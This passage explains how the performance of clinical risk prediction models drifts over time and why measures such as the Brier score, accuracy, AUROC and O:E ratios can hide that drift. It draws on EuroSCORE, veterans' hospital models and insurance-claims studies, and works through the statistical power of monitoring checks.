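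When events become rarer, the Brier score can improve even as a model's calibration gets worse. Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk of death for every patient, and 4% die. Its Brier score is 0.0384. Treatment then improves and the death rate falls to 2%, but the model still predicts 4%. The predicted risk is now double the actual death rate, yet the Brier score improves to 0.0200.

The reason is that the expected Brier score has two parts. For patients with a true risk r and a predicted risk p, it is

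r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the predicted risk is correct, and the second is the penalty for predicting the wrong risk. As the death rate falls from 4% to 2%, the first part shrinks from 0.0384 to 0.0196. The second grows from zero to only 0.0004, because the error of two percentage points is small once squared.

A scaled version of the Brier score partly solves this problem. A score of 0 means the model does only as well as giving every patient the current event rate, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. In the example, the scaled score falls from 0 to about −0.02, which correctly indicates a decline but would be easy to overlook.

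### Proper and improper measures

Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no other predictions can score better than the correct probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) sorted 32 measures by this standard and by whether each one has a clear purpose. They distinguish three levels:

| Type | Average score of wrong predictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper | Always worse than that of correct ones | Brier score |
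| Semi-proper | Can equal that of correct ones | AUROC, AUPRC, O:E ratio |
| Improper | Can be better than that of correct ones | Accuracy and F1 at most clinical thresholds |

Accuracy is improper because it gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, while clinical thresholds usually weight them differently. Some doctors use ADNEX with a 10% threshold to choose between conservative surgery and a more extensive operation for cancer. That threshold implies that they will accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman who has cancer.

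Suppose ten women each have a true cancer risk of 20%, and two of them have cancer. A correct model flags all ten, so its accuracy is 20%. A model that wrongly gives each woman a 5% risk flags none of them. It misses both cancers, but its accuracy is 80%.

The same thing happened in the simulation, which also used a 10% threshold. The correct predictions had an accuracy of 0.41, while one distorted version reached 0.74 even though it predicted over a third fewer events than occurred.

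In 894 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumor, there were 23% more cancers than the ADNEX model predicted. The researchers recalibrated the model on the same women, which by design made the predicted total match the actual number. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, and AUROC stayed at 0.911 because recalibration did not change the order of the predictions. But accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76.

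Because the predictions were higher, more women were above the 10% threshold. The model now caught 98% of cancers instead of 95%, but it correctly cleared only 42% of the women without cancer, down from 64%. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone would have concluded that the repair had made it worse.

Even a strictly proper measure is reliable only for comparing predictions on the same patients. The Brier score is strictly proper, yet it improved when the death rate fell and the model's predictions became wrong. In that second period, a model that predicted 2% would have scored 0.0196, slightly better than the outdated model's 0.0200. To see the error, a hospital would have to compare the two models on the later patients, rather than the outdated model's scores from the two periods.

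### Five measures in one score

Some researchers combine several measures, hoping that one will make up for another's weaknesses. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, 2024) did this with records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the United Kingdom, of whom 2.76% died in the hospital. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016, then tested them and EuroSCORE II, an established risk score, on operations from January 2017 to March 2019.

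Their composite score is the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) of five measures: AUROC, F1, net benefit, 1 minus the expected calibration error and 1 minus the Brier score. Net benefit counts correct alerts and subtracts false alarms, which are weighted according to the decision threshold. The researchers added a similar figure for patients the model did not flag and averaged the result over all thresholds.

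The best model overall was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its components over the whole test period were:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 − calibration error | 0.996 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.976 |
| Net benefit | 0.904 |
| AUROC | 0.834 |
| F1 | 0.279 |
| Composite | 0.728 |

The composite score declined for all six models. For XGBoost, it fell by about 0.02 over the 27 months. The trend in AUROC accounts for only about a sixth of that, and the trends in calibration, Brier score and net benefit were very small, so most of the decline must come from F1. But F1 also falls when deaths become rarer, so the composite can't distinguish a worsening model from safer surgery.

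F1 has so much influence because a geometric mean responds to percentage changes, and F1 is by far the smallest component. A drop of 0.028 in F1 would lower the composite by 0.015, while the same drop in the calibration component would lower it by only 0.004.

Calibration has little influence on the composite score partly because deaths are rare. If a perfectly calibrated model began to predict twice the true risk for every patient, the average error would be only 2.76 percentage points, and the calibration component would fall from 1 to about 0.97. That drop would lower the composite by about 0.004, a fifth of XGBoost's actual decline. The Brier component is even less sensitive. A forecast that gave every patient the average risk of 2.76% would score about 0.973, almost as much as XGBoost's 0.976.

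Merging the measures into one score also hid differences between models. By March 2019, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had better AUROC, calibration and net benefit than XGBoost, but XGBoost still had the highest composite score. A logistic regression model's composite score declined although its calibration did not change significantly.

Zeng (2024), in *Peer Review of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”*, objected that the composite is hard to interpret because its five measures assess different things, and recommended reporting them separately. Zeng also pointed out that the declines were small and asked what they meant for patients. In *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”* (2024), the researchers answered that a single score can be used to rank models when individual measures disagree, and that readers can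 then look at the components.

The components are published, so readers can check what drove the composite. A composite may be a reasonable shortcut for choosing one model out of six, though the choice then depends heavily on F1. It is much less useful for detecting a model's decline, because a hospital needs to know what went wrong before it can fix the model. A poorly calibrated model may only need recalibration, whereas one that ranks patients badly may need new predictors.

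### The case for keeping AUROC

Critics argue that AUROC is misleading for rare events. A model can have a high AUROC even though most of its alerts are false. The flu model, for example, has an AUROC of 0.85, but most of its October alerts are false. AUROC also does not account for how much harm a missed case or a false alarm does.

Van Calster and colleagues (2024) disagree that these points make AUROC misleading. AUROC is a good measure of how well a model separates patients with the event from those without it, whether the event is rare or common. The rarity of the event and the harm of each kind of error are separate matters, and a hospital should assess that harm with a measure designed for the purpose, such as net benefit.

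They consider AUPRC and F1 poor substitutes because both leave out true negatives, the patients whom a model correctly identifies as low-risk. These patients matter because a correct low-risk result can spare them an unnecessary operation. AUPRC also depends on both how well the model ranks patients and the event rate, so a change in AUPRC could come from either.

The researchers who make this defense also say that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful. They recommend reporting AUROC with a plot of predicted risks against observed event rates, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same set.

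The argument is convincing for a model tested once on one group of patients, but tracking a model over time is harder because each period brings different patients. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) themselves warn against comparing models using results from different populations, and the same caution applies to comparing one model's AUROC between years. A hospital could calculate the model-based AUROC for both years to see how much of any change its patient mix explains, but this assumes that the predicted risks are correct. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a version that first recalibrates the predictions to the new patients, which requires knowing their outcomes.

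## Calibration drift: predicted risks that no longer match event rates

Calibration drift is a worsening over time in how well predicted risks match observed event rates. A hospital can check for it once it knows its patients' outcomes. There are several measures of calibration, and a model can score perfectly on most of them while being badly wrong in some other respect.

### The average error

The simplest check compares totals. If yᵢ is 1 when patient i has the event and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is that patient's predicted risk, then

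O:E = Σᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

The calibration intercept measures the same error in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). It is the value of a that best fits the outcomes in

logit P(Yᵢ = 1) = a + logit(pᵢ)

The intercept a is the amount an analyst would have to add to every patient's log-odds to make the predicted number of events match the actual number. A negative value means the model overestimates risk. The intercept is 0 exactly when O:E is 1, so both measures detect the same errors.

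The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio and the calibration intercept can give different impressions of the size of miscalibration. For the ovarian tumor model ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues (2024) report an O:E ratio of 1.23 and an intercept of 0.81. Correcting for that intercept multiplies each woman's predicted odds of cancer by about 2.2, raising a predicted risk of 10% to 20% and one of 50% to 69%. The ratio looks milder because nearly half the women had cancer, and a risk above 50% cannot double.

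Both measures miss errors that cancel out. The outdated model in the invented hospital overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones, but it still predicted the right total number of events, so O:E was 1 and the intercept was 0.

### Spread and shape

The calibration slope does detect that error. It is the value of b in

logit P(Yᵢ = 1) = α + b logit(pᵢ)

where the analyst fits α and b together. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme: too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. For the outdated model, the slope is 0.33.

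But the slope does not measure whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. If better treatment halves every patient's odds of the event, O:E falls but the slope stays at 1, so analysts need both measures.

A model can be miscalibrated even when its predicted number of events matches the observed number and its calibration slope is 1. Suppose a model assigns risks of 20%, 50% and 80% to three groups of 100 patients, and the groups have 25, 40 and 85 events. The model predicts 150 events in total, and 150 occur. The slope is also exactly 1, because the underestimates in the lowest and highest groups balance each other. Yet the predictions for the middle group are ten percentage points too high.

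A calibration curve makes this visible. For each predicted risk x, it plots the event rate among patients who received that prediction:

c(x) = P(Y = 1 | p = x)

For a well-calibrated model, the curve follows the diagonal, c(x) = x. Few patients share the same prediction, so analysts estimate the curve by grouping patients by predicted risk or fitting a smooth line. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used equal-sized groups for their curves at the two German hospitals.

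Grouping can hide errors when one group contains very different predictions. Even a perfect calibration curve is only an average over everyone with the same predicted risk, so a prediction of 20% may be right overall but too low for men and too high for women. Van Calster and colleagues use the term strong calibration for predictions that are right for every combination of features, and they consider it unachievable in practice.

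### Reducing the curve to one number

Comparing dozens of curves by eye is awkward, so researchers often reduce each curve to a single number. If group k contains nₖ of the N patients, with an average predicted risk p̄ₖ and an observed event rate ȳₖ, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the maximum calibration error (MCE) are

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

MCE = maxₖ |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted risk and observed event rate across groups of patients, and maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap. Both use absolute differences, so an overestimate in one group cannot cancel an underestimate in another, but neither shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk.

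Both also count random variation as error. In a group of 100 patients with a true risk of 10%, the observed rate will differ from 10% by about 2.4 percentage points on average, even if every prediction is correct. Across ten such groups, the largest gap will typically be five or six points.

When an event is rare, ECE can be very small even if the model is badly wrong about the patients with the highest predicted risk. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 0.5% risk for 9,800 of 10,000 patients, but predicts 40% for the other 200, whose true risk is 20%. ECE is 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.004. A model whose predictions were too high by 0.4 percentage points for every patient would have the same ECE.

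MCE is 0.20 if the 200 high-risk patients form their own group. If the analyst instead uses ten equal-sized groups, those patients share the top group with 800 low-risk patients. That group's average prediction is 8.4% and its event rate is 4.4%, so MCE falls to 0.04. The O:E ratio of 0.69 is a better warning here because patients with almost no risk add few observed or expected events.

The table shows how the invented errors affect each measure. The halved odds apply to the hospital that had correct predictions of 10%, 30% and 50%.

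| Error | O:E | Intercept | Slope | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions too extreme | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| True odds halved for everyone | 0.63 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.110 | 0.167 |
| Middle group overestimated | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| Rare event, high-risk patients overestimated | 0.69 | −0.48 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.200 |

### EuroSCORE and a decade of heart surgery

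EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts death in the hospital after heart surgery, is one of the best-documented cases of calibration drift. Its developers used European data from 1995. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe what happened when researchers applied it to 317,292 operations in a British and Irish registry:

| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
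| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| O:E ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

By the end, the formula predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. Anyone who followed only the c-statistic would have had no reason to worry, because it varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

Observed mortality fell by about a third while predicted mortality rose by about a third. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on such patients as anesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, in which case better care both lowered observed mortality and raised predicted mortality. More thorough recording of risk factors could also have raised the predictions without any change in the patients.

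Figures by age help separate these explanations. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers UK operations from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 80 or older, average predicted mortality rose only slightly, from 14.2% to 15.0%, but observed mortality halved, from 8.9% to 4.4%. The O:E ratio therefore fell from 0.63 to 0.29, almost entirely because more patients survived. Among those aged 70 to 79, the ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.28, and rising predictions contributed much more to the fall than in the older group.

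An error of this size matters for judging hospitals as well as advising patients. With a national O:E ratio of 0.37, a hospital whose patients died at twice the national rate for their predicted risk would have had a ratio of 0.74, and so would still have seemed to do better than expected.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the weights of the risk factors change over time. The weight of an operation's urgency stayed fairly stable, but poor left ventricular function and thoracic aortic surgery became less dangerous than the fixed formula assumed. Lowering every patient's predicted risk by the same factor would therefore not have corrected every error, though the changes were evidently too small to visibly worsen the ranking of patients by risk.

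The formula's developers introduced a replacement in 2012. According to *EuroSCORE II*, the old logistic formula predicted 7.57% mortality in the new data, but only 3.9% of patients died. In the data reserved for testing, the new formula predicted 3.95% mortality, and 4.18% of patients died. Its AUROC was 0.81, so the main gain was in calibration.

EuroSCORE II has since overestimated risk in the Netherlands, by an amount that varied from quarter to quarter. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. The quarterly ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, while the calibration slope stayed around 1 and AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.89. There were only 103 deaths in an average quarter, so chance alone could easily move the ratio by a tenth.

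The researchers found no substantial change in performance over the seven years, even though the share of elective operations fell from 75% to 54%. The Dutch miscalibration was therefore steady, and a single recalibration might largely correct it, whereas the original EuroSCORE kept getting worse. One quarter's O:E ratio cannot distinguish these two patterns. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* notes that developers have since produced a EuroSCORE 3 to update the predictions.

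### Does the modeling method matter?

EuroSCORE is a regression formula with few predictors, so a more flexible model might hold up better. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) tested this at US veterans' hospitals in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They used common regression and machine-learning methods to build seven models that predicted sudden kidney injury beginning during a hospital stay. They built the models on admissions from 2003 and tracked their performance for nine years.

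All seven models maintained their discrimination, with c-statistics of about 0.75, while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If a model had kept predicting an average risk of 7.7%, its O:E ratio would have dropped to 0.81.

Every model increasingly overestimated risk, but the regression models overestimated it most. The random forest and the neural network stayed well calibrated over a wider range of predicted risks, covering more of the admissions, and their overestimates remained small. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimates to the falling injury rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how strongly each predictor was associated with the injury.

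A companion study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), used seven methods to predict death within 30 days of admission. Its results partly agree. One regression model, which used an L2 penalty to shrink its weights toward zero, drifted about as little as the random forest.

| | Kidney injury | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2003 | 2006 |
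| Test data | Next nine years | 2007–2013 |
| Discrimination | Maintained by all models | Maintained by all models |
| Most regressions | Growing overestimates | Largest drift |
| L2-penalized regression | Growing overestimates | Smaller drift |
| Random forest | Small, stable overestimates | Smaller drift |
| Neural network | Small, stable overestimates | Stable calibration |
| Changes linked to drift | Event rate, predictor associations | Patient mix |

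Flexible models might drift less because changes in patient mix affect them less. A simple regression can be right on average while overestimating risk for some kinds of patients. When those patients become more common, its average prediction becomes too high. A model that fits each kind of patient more closely has less of this error.

Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers both outcomes, reports that calibration deteriorated with every method and links the overestimates to falling event rates. The mortality paper, however, reports that the neural network remained stable and that drift was not linked to the event rate. Both report that the random forest and neural network drifted less than most regressions, but their disagreement about event rates makes the cause of the drift less certain.

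By contrast, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression had a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. The review is a secondhand source and not entirely reliable. It describes a slope of 1.567 in another study as severe overestimation, although a slope above 1 means that predictions are too close to the average. Still, choosing a neural network does not remove the need to check its calibration.

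### A thirst model four months later

Calibration can also fail within months. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (Zhan, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a boosted-tree model built at a hospital in Nanjing, China. The model uses six features, including blood loss and the length of the operation, to predict which patients will have moderate-to-severe thirst when they reach the recovery room. The researchers trained it on 650 patients from January 2023 to March 2024 and tested it on 278 others from the same months. They then applied it, unchanged, to 152 patients from April to August 2024, 77 of whom had thirst this severe.

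| | Same-period test (278 patients) | Later test (152 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.192 |

AUROC fell only slightly, but the predictions had become too high on average and far too extreme. At a threshold of 50%, the model flagged 32 of the 75 later patients who did not have the outcome.

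The later sample is small, with only 75 patients in the smaller outcome group. Early advice cited by Van Calster and colleagues (2024) was to have at least 100 to 200. The 95% confidence interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.79, is entirely below 1, so there is little doubt that the predictions were too extreme, but how extreme they were remains quite uncertain.

The cause of the change is unclear. Neither the rate of thirst nor any of the six features differed significantly from the earlier period, so Zhan and colleagues infer that the patient mix remained generally stable. Their results cast some doubt on this inference. Their sensitivity and specificity figures imply that the model flagged about 55% of patients in the same-period test but 70% of the later patients. A fixed model can flag a larger share only if its inputs change. The features may have occurred in different combinations, or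 the software may have processed them differently. Chance could account for some of the increase, though probably not all of it.

*Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) followed a model through successive variants of COVID-19. An index of calibration error, for which 0 is perfect, rose from 0.02 in the first group of patients to 0.12 in the Omicron group, where AUROC was 0.74. The researchers concluded that the model remained accurate, since the rise in the index was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). But the confidence interval for the Omicron index runs from 0.04 to 0.47, so the data are also compatible with a serious loss of calibration.

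### Why calibration usually moves first

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 studies that tried to protect clinical models against temporal shift. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, while discrimination worsened in only three of 12.

The sample behind this contrast is selective. Researchers usually try to fix models that already have a problem, and Davis is the lead author of four of the 15 papers. The studies also had no common standard for how large a change counts as deterioration.

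The pattern still makes mathematical sense, because many changes in medicine raise or lower risk for nearly everyone, which makes the predictions wrong but barely affects the ranking. Halving everyone's odds in the invented hospital lowers O:E from 1 to 0.63, but AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.72. In eight of the 15 studies, researchers associated the shift with a change in the outcome rate, and in two they mentioned changes in the relationship between predictors and outcome.

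AUROC may hardly move even when a change affects some patients more than others. Small changes in the weights mostly reorder patients whose risks were nearly equal, so it can take quite a few of these changes to make a model's ranking noticeably worse.

Discrimination sometimes changes before calibration does. Van Amsterdam argues that the order depends on whether a model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects. A prognosis model typically predicts an effect, such as death, from causes such as age and existing disease. If the patient mix changes, the distribution of these predictors, P(X), changes, but the risk for a patient with given predictors, P(Y|X), stays the same, so discrimination changes and calibration does not. A diagnosis model typically predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes. A change in patient mix then changes how common the disease is, P(Y),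 but not how often patients with or without it have each symptom, P(X|Y), so calibration changes while discrimination stays the same.

EuroSCORE and the veterans' models are all prognosis models, so on this account a change in patient mix alone should not have affected their calibration. Their calibration drifted, so something else was wrong. Patients with the same recorded features may have become less likely to die, as the halving of mortality among heart-surgery patients over 80 suggests. Or the model may never have been accurate for the kinds of patients who became more common. The second explanation fits the veterans' mortality study, in which most of the regression models drifted as the patient mix changed but the neural network did not.

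Discrimination can also fall when features lose their meaning. Guo and colleagues found worse discrimination in three studies, all of which used data from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that changed its record system around 2008. Calibration usually suffers too, but not every measure will show it. The outdated model's O:E ratio stayed at 1 when its features became less informative, so a hospital that tracked only that ratio would have missed the decline.

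## How averages over patients and small samples hide a decline

The outdated model's O:E ratio stayed at 1 because its errors at high and low risks cancelled out. Errors can also cancel out between different kinds of patients or between good and bad months, sometimes without changing any overall measure. Even a decline that lowers a measure can go unnoticed if there are too few events to distinguish it from chance.

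### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a model predicts 500 deaths among a hospital's 5,000 patients in a year, and 500 patients die. One in ten of the patients lives in a nursing home.

| Group | Patients | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home residents | 500 | 50 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Everyone else | 4,500 | 450 | 400 | 0.89 |
| All patients | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |

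The model predicts an average risk of 10% for both groups, but 20% of the nursing home residents die. With a decision threshold of 15%, it would not flag many residents whose true risk is above the threshold.

In some cases, only comparing residents with other patients can reveal this error, because no measure calculated for all patients together changes. Suppose the predictions were correct for both groups a year earlier, and both groups have the same spread of predicted risks, none above 50%. At each predicted risk, one patient in ten is a resident whose actual risk is now twice the prediction, and the other nine have an actual risk 11% below it. Their combined event rate equals the prediction, so the calibration curve stays on the diagonal. AUROC, the Brier score and the alert rate don't change either, because they depend only on predictions and outcomes, and the number of deaths at each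 predicted risk is the same as before.

### A scan of 1,010 prediction tasks

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, looked for temporal shift in the records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They chose 242 outcomes, including new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and procedures, and trained models to predict whether each would occur in the next three months. They counted one outcome in one year as a task and examined 1,010 tasks from 2015 to 2020.

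For each task, the researchers trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on held-out data from the current year. They counted a task as shifted if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. In the population as a whole, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020. But 93.0% of tasks had shifted in at least one subgroup.

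To find the subgroups, Ji and colleagues marked each record for which the newer model's prediction was closer to the actual outcome. They then fitted a decision tree to predict these marks from the patient's features and outcome, and tested the two models on the held-out records that the tree selected.

The 93.0% probably overstates the problem, because the tree could use outcomes to select patients. It could group patients who had the event and received a higher prediction from the newer model with patients who did not have the event and received a lower one. The newer model would rank such a group better even if the two models differed only by chance, and using held-out records does not remove this advantage. Chance is unlikely to explain everything, since for one outcome, models from different years disagreed more than two models from the same year. But a hospital could not use such a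 group to decide whose predictions to distrust, because it would need to know the patients' outcomes first.

The 9.7% may also be too low because the test used AUROC, so a task in which every patient's risk halved might not count as shifted.

One of the shifts had a clear cause that affected some patients much more than others. Around 2019, Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 or older, stopped covering consultations for hospital inpatients. The share of all patients who had one fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among patients with congestive heart failure, who are more likely to be on Medicare, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. A model that still predicted the earlier rates would predict about 1.5 times the actual rate overall, but about four times the actual rate for patients with heart failure.

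The researchers also tried a more common check, which compares one model's AUROC in two successive years. It missed 61 of the 98 shifted tasks and flagged 35 others that did not meet their definition of a shift. Predicting colonoscopies was one of the missed tasks. The share of people having one fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020, yet the 2019 model's AUROC was higher that year than in 2019. A hospital following that score would have had no reason to replace the model, even though one trained on 2020 data did much better.

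### A bad quarter in a good year

Averaging over a long period can hide a recent change in the same way. For example, a model might predict 100 events every quarter and slightly underestimate risk in the first three, when 110 events occur per quarter. In October, the hospital introduces a better treatment, and only 70 events occur in the last quarter. The O:E ratio is exactly 1 for the year but 0.70 for the last quarter. Even if the model had been perfectly calibrated for the first three quarters, the yearly ratio would have been 0.93, which few people would find alarming.

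A rolling 12-month average, updated every month, would show the change sooner, but only gradually. If the monthly ratio drops from 1 to 0.70 and stays there, the rolling average will be about 0.98 after one month and 0.93 after three, and it will take a full year to reach 0.70.

Shorter windows detect changes faster but give noisier results. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) compares windows of 15, 30 and 45 days for a measure of change in medical images. Longer windows delayed detection and smoothed out rapid changes, but made the measure less uncertain. In an image-classification test, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that short windows worked better for abrupt changes and long ones for gradual changes. Neither result comes from a clinical risk model, such as those hospitals use for sepsis,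 but the reason is general. Short windows contain less old data to dilute a sudden change, but a gradual change is easier to detect with the additional cases in a longer window.

No single monitoring period is best, so a hospital can reasonably use two. A monthly count of alerts might catch a broken data feed, while a yearly calibration check would be better at finding a slow change in patients' risk.

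### Too few events

How noisy an AUROC is depends mainly on the number of events. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a simple way to estimate its standard error, the typical size of its random variation. If A is the AUROC, N₊ the number of patients with the event and N₋ the number without it, then

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (N₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (N₊N₋)}

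Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the event both rank above one without it, and Q₂ is the probability that one patient with the event ranks above two without it. These can be approximated as

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

The approximations assume a particular distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave very similar standard errors.

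For a model with an AUROC of 0.96 in a year with 200 events and 10,000 non-events, Q₁ is 0.9231, Q₂ is 0.9404 and A² is 0.9216. The three terms in the square brackets are about 0.04, 0.29 and 188.06. Dividing their sum by 2,000,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.0097.

Nearly all of this comes from the third term, which after the division is roughly (Q₂ − A²)/N₊, so the number of non-events has almost no effect. With 100,000 non-events instead of 10,000, the standard error would still be 0.0097, while four times as many events would halve it. An AUROC calculated from a million patients can therefore be very imprecise if few of them have the event.

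The standard error of the difference between two such years is √2 times as large, or 0.0137. A difference usually has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.027 here, to count as significant. A smaller true fall will usually not reach significance. Yet a fall from 0.960 to 0.933 would be substantial, because the share of pairs in the wrong order would rise from 4% to 6.7%. AUROC would have to fall by between 0.04 and 0.05 for the test to detect a decline four times out of five.

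Shorter windows make the problem worse. The table divides the same hospital's patients evenly over the year and compares two windows of equal length.

| Window | Events | Standard error of AUROC | Fall needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 200 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| Quarter | 50 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| Month | 17 | 0.033 | 0.092 |

Dividing patients into groups has the same effect. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data from 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals to study models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. In their first test, on about 34,000 operations from 2013, the model for death had an AUROC of 0.877 (95% confidence interval 0.858 to 0.895). Its AUROC was 0.023 higher for women than for men, but the interval for that difference ran from 0.218 lower to 0.122 higher. Only about 2,600 of the operations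 were on women, and probably fewer than 30 of those were followed by a death. The test therefore could not rule out that the model was much worse for women than for men.

### When a fall is not significant

A non-significant result, such as one from the Z tests that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used at two German hospitals, is not evidence that a model is stable, though it is easily mistaken for it. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned against the same mistake in medical trials. One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100, which left them a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up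 to 20 percentage points.

Several non-significant results can also show a clear effect when combined. Altman and Bland report that only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack showed a significant effect, yet together the trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Similarly, a model's AUROC could fall by 0.015 a year for four years, from 0.96 to 0.90, without any year differing significantly from the one before. With 200 events a year, comparing the first and last years would probably detect the decline, which is a good reason to keep a fixed reference period.

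A confidence interval is more informative than a significance test because it shows how large a fall the data cannot rule out. If the hospital with 200 events a year measures an AUROC of 0.96 one year and 0.95 the next, the fall of 0.01 is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of 0.018 to a fall of 0.038.

Before it sees the results, the hospital should set a margin, which is the largest fall it would tolerate. It can call the model stable only if the whole interval lies within that margin. It can do so with a margin of 0.05, but with a margin of 0.02 it can show neither that the model is stable nor that the decline is too large, and it needs more data. Even if the model had not changed, the hospital would need about 740 events a year for an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 0.02.

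Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test because it limits only how much worse the result can be. An equivalence test sets limits in both directions, which suits the O:E ratio better because predictions can be too high or too low. A group with 20 expected and 20 observed deaths has an O:E ratio of 1, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5, which is too wide to show that the predictions are accurate.

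Choosing the margin is a matter of judgment. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) compares heart-transplant models with simpler scoring charts derived from them. A chart passed if its confidence interval showed that it kept more than 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUROC exceeded 0.5, the score for random guessing. If a hospital applied this rule over time, a model that began at 0.96 could fall almost to 0.914 and still pass. Near that limit, it would rank more than twice as many pairs of patients in the wrong order as it did at the start. Many hospitals would presumably want a stricter margin.

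The performance test that Dolin and colleagues propose has as its null hypothesis that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerated amount. They recommend it for demonstrating sustained performance, but a hospital with very few events would nearly always pass because it would have too little data to reject the null hypothesis. To demonstrate stability, the null hypothesis has to be that performance has fallen by more than that amount, so that a hospital with too little data fails to show stability.

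### Choosing which groups to check

Checking more groups over shorter periods makes errors less likely to cancel out, but leaves fewer events for each check. More checks also produce more false alarms. Checking ten groups every quarter means 40 tests a year, and at the usual 5% significance level, about two will be significant even if nothing has changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* notes that small institutions may have to choose between frequent checks and sensitive ones.

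Choosing a few groups in advance, such as men and women or age bands, limits the number of tests and lets a hospital focus on patients it has reason to worry about. In the veterans' surgery study, Davis and colleagues checked performance by sex and race every quarter for ten years. The pneumonia model's accuracy declined for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Its calibration worsened among men but stayed stable among women. Women had only about 9% of the operations, so the overall trend mostly reflected the results for men.

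The team also recalibrated the models whenever overall calibration worsened. This improved the pneumonia model's accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between the two groups. Even among 1.7 million operations, the other racial groups were too small to study separately.

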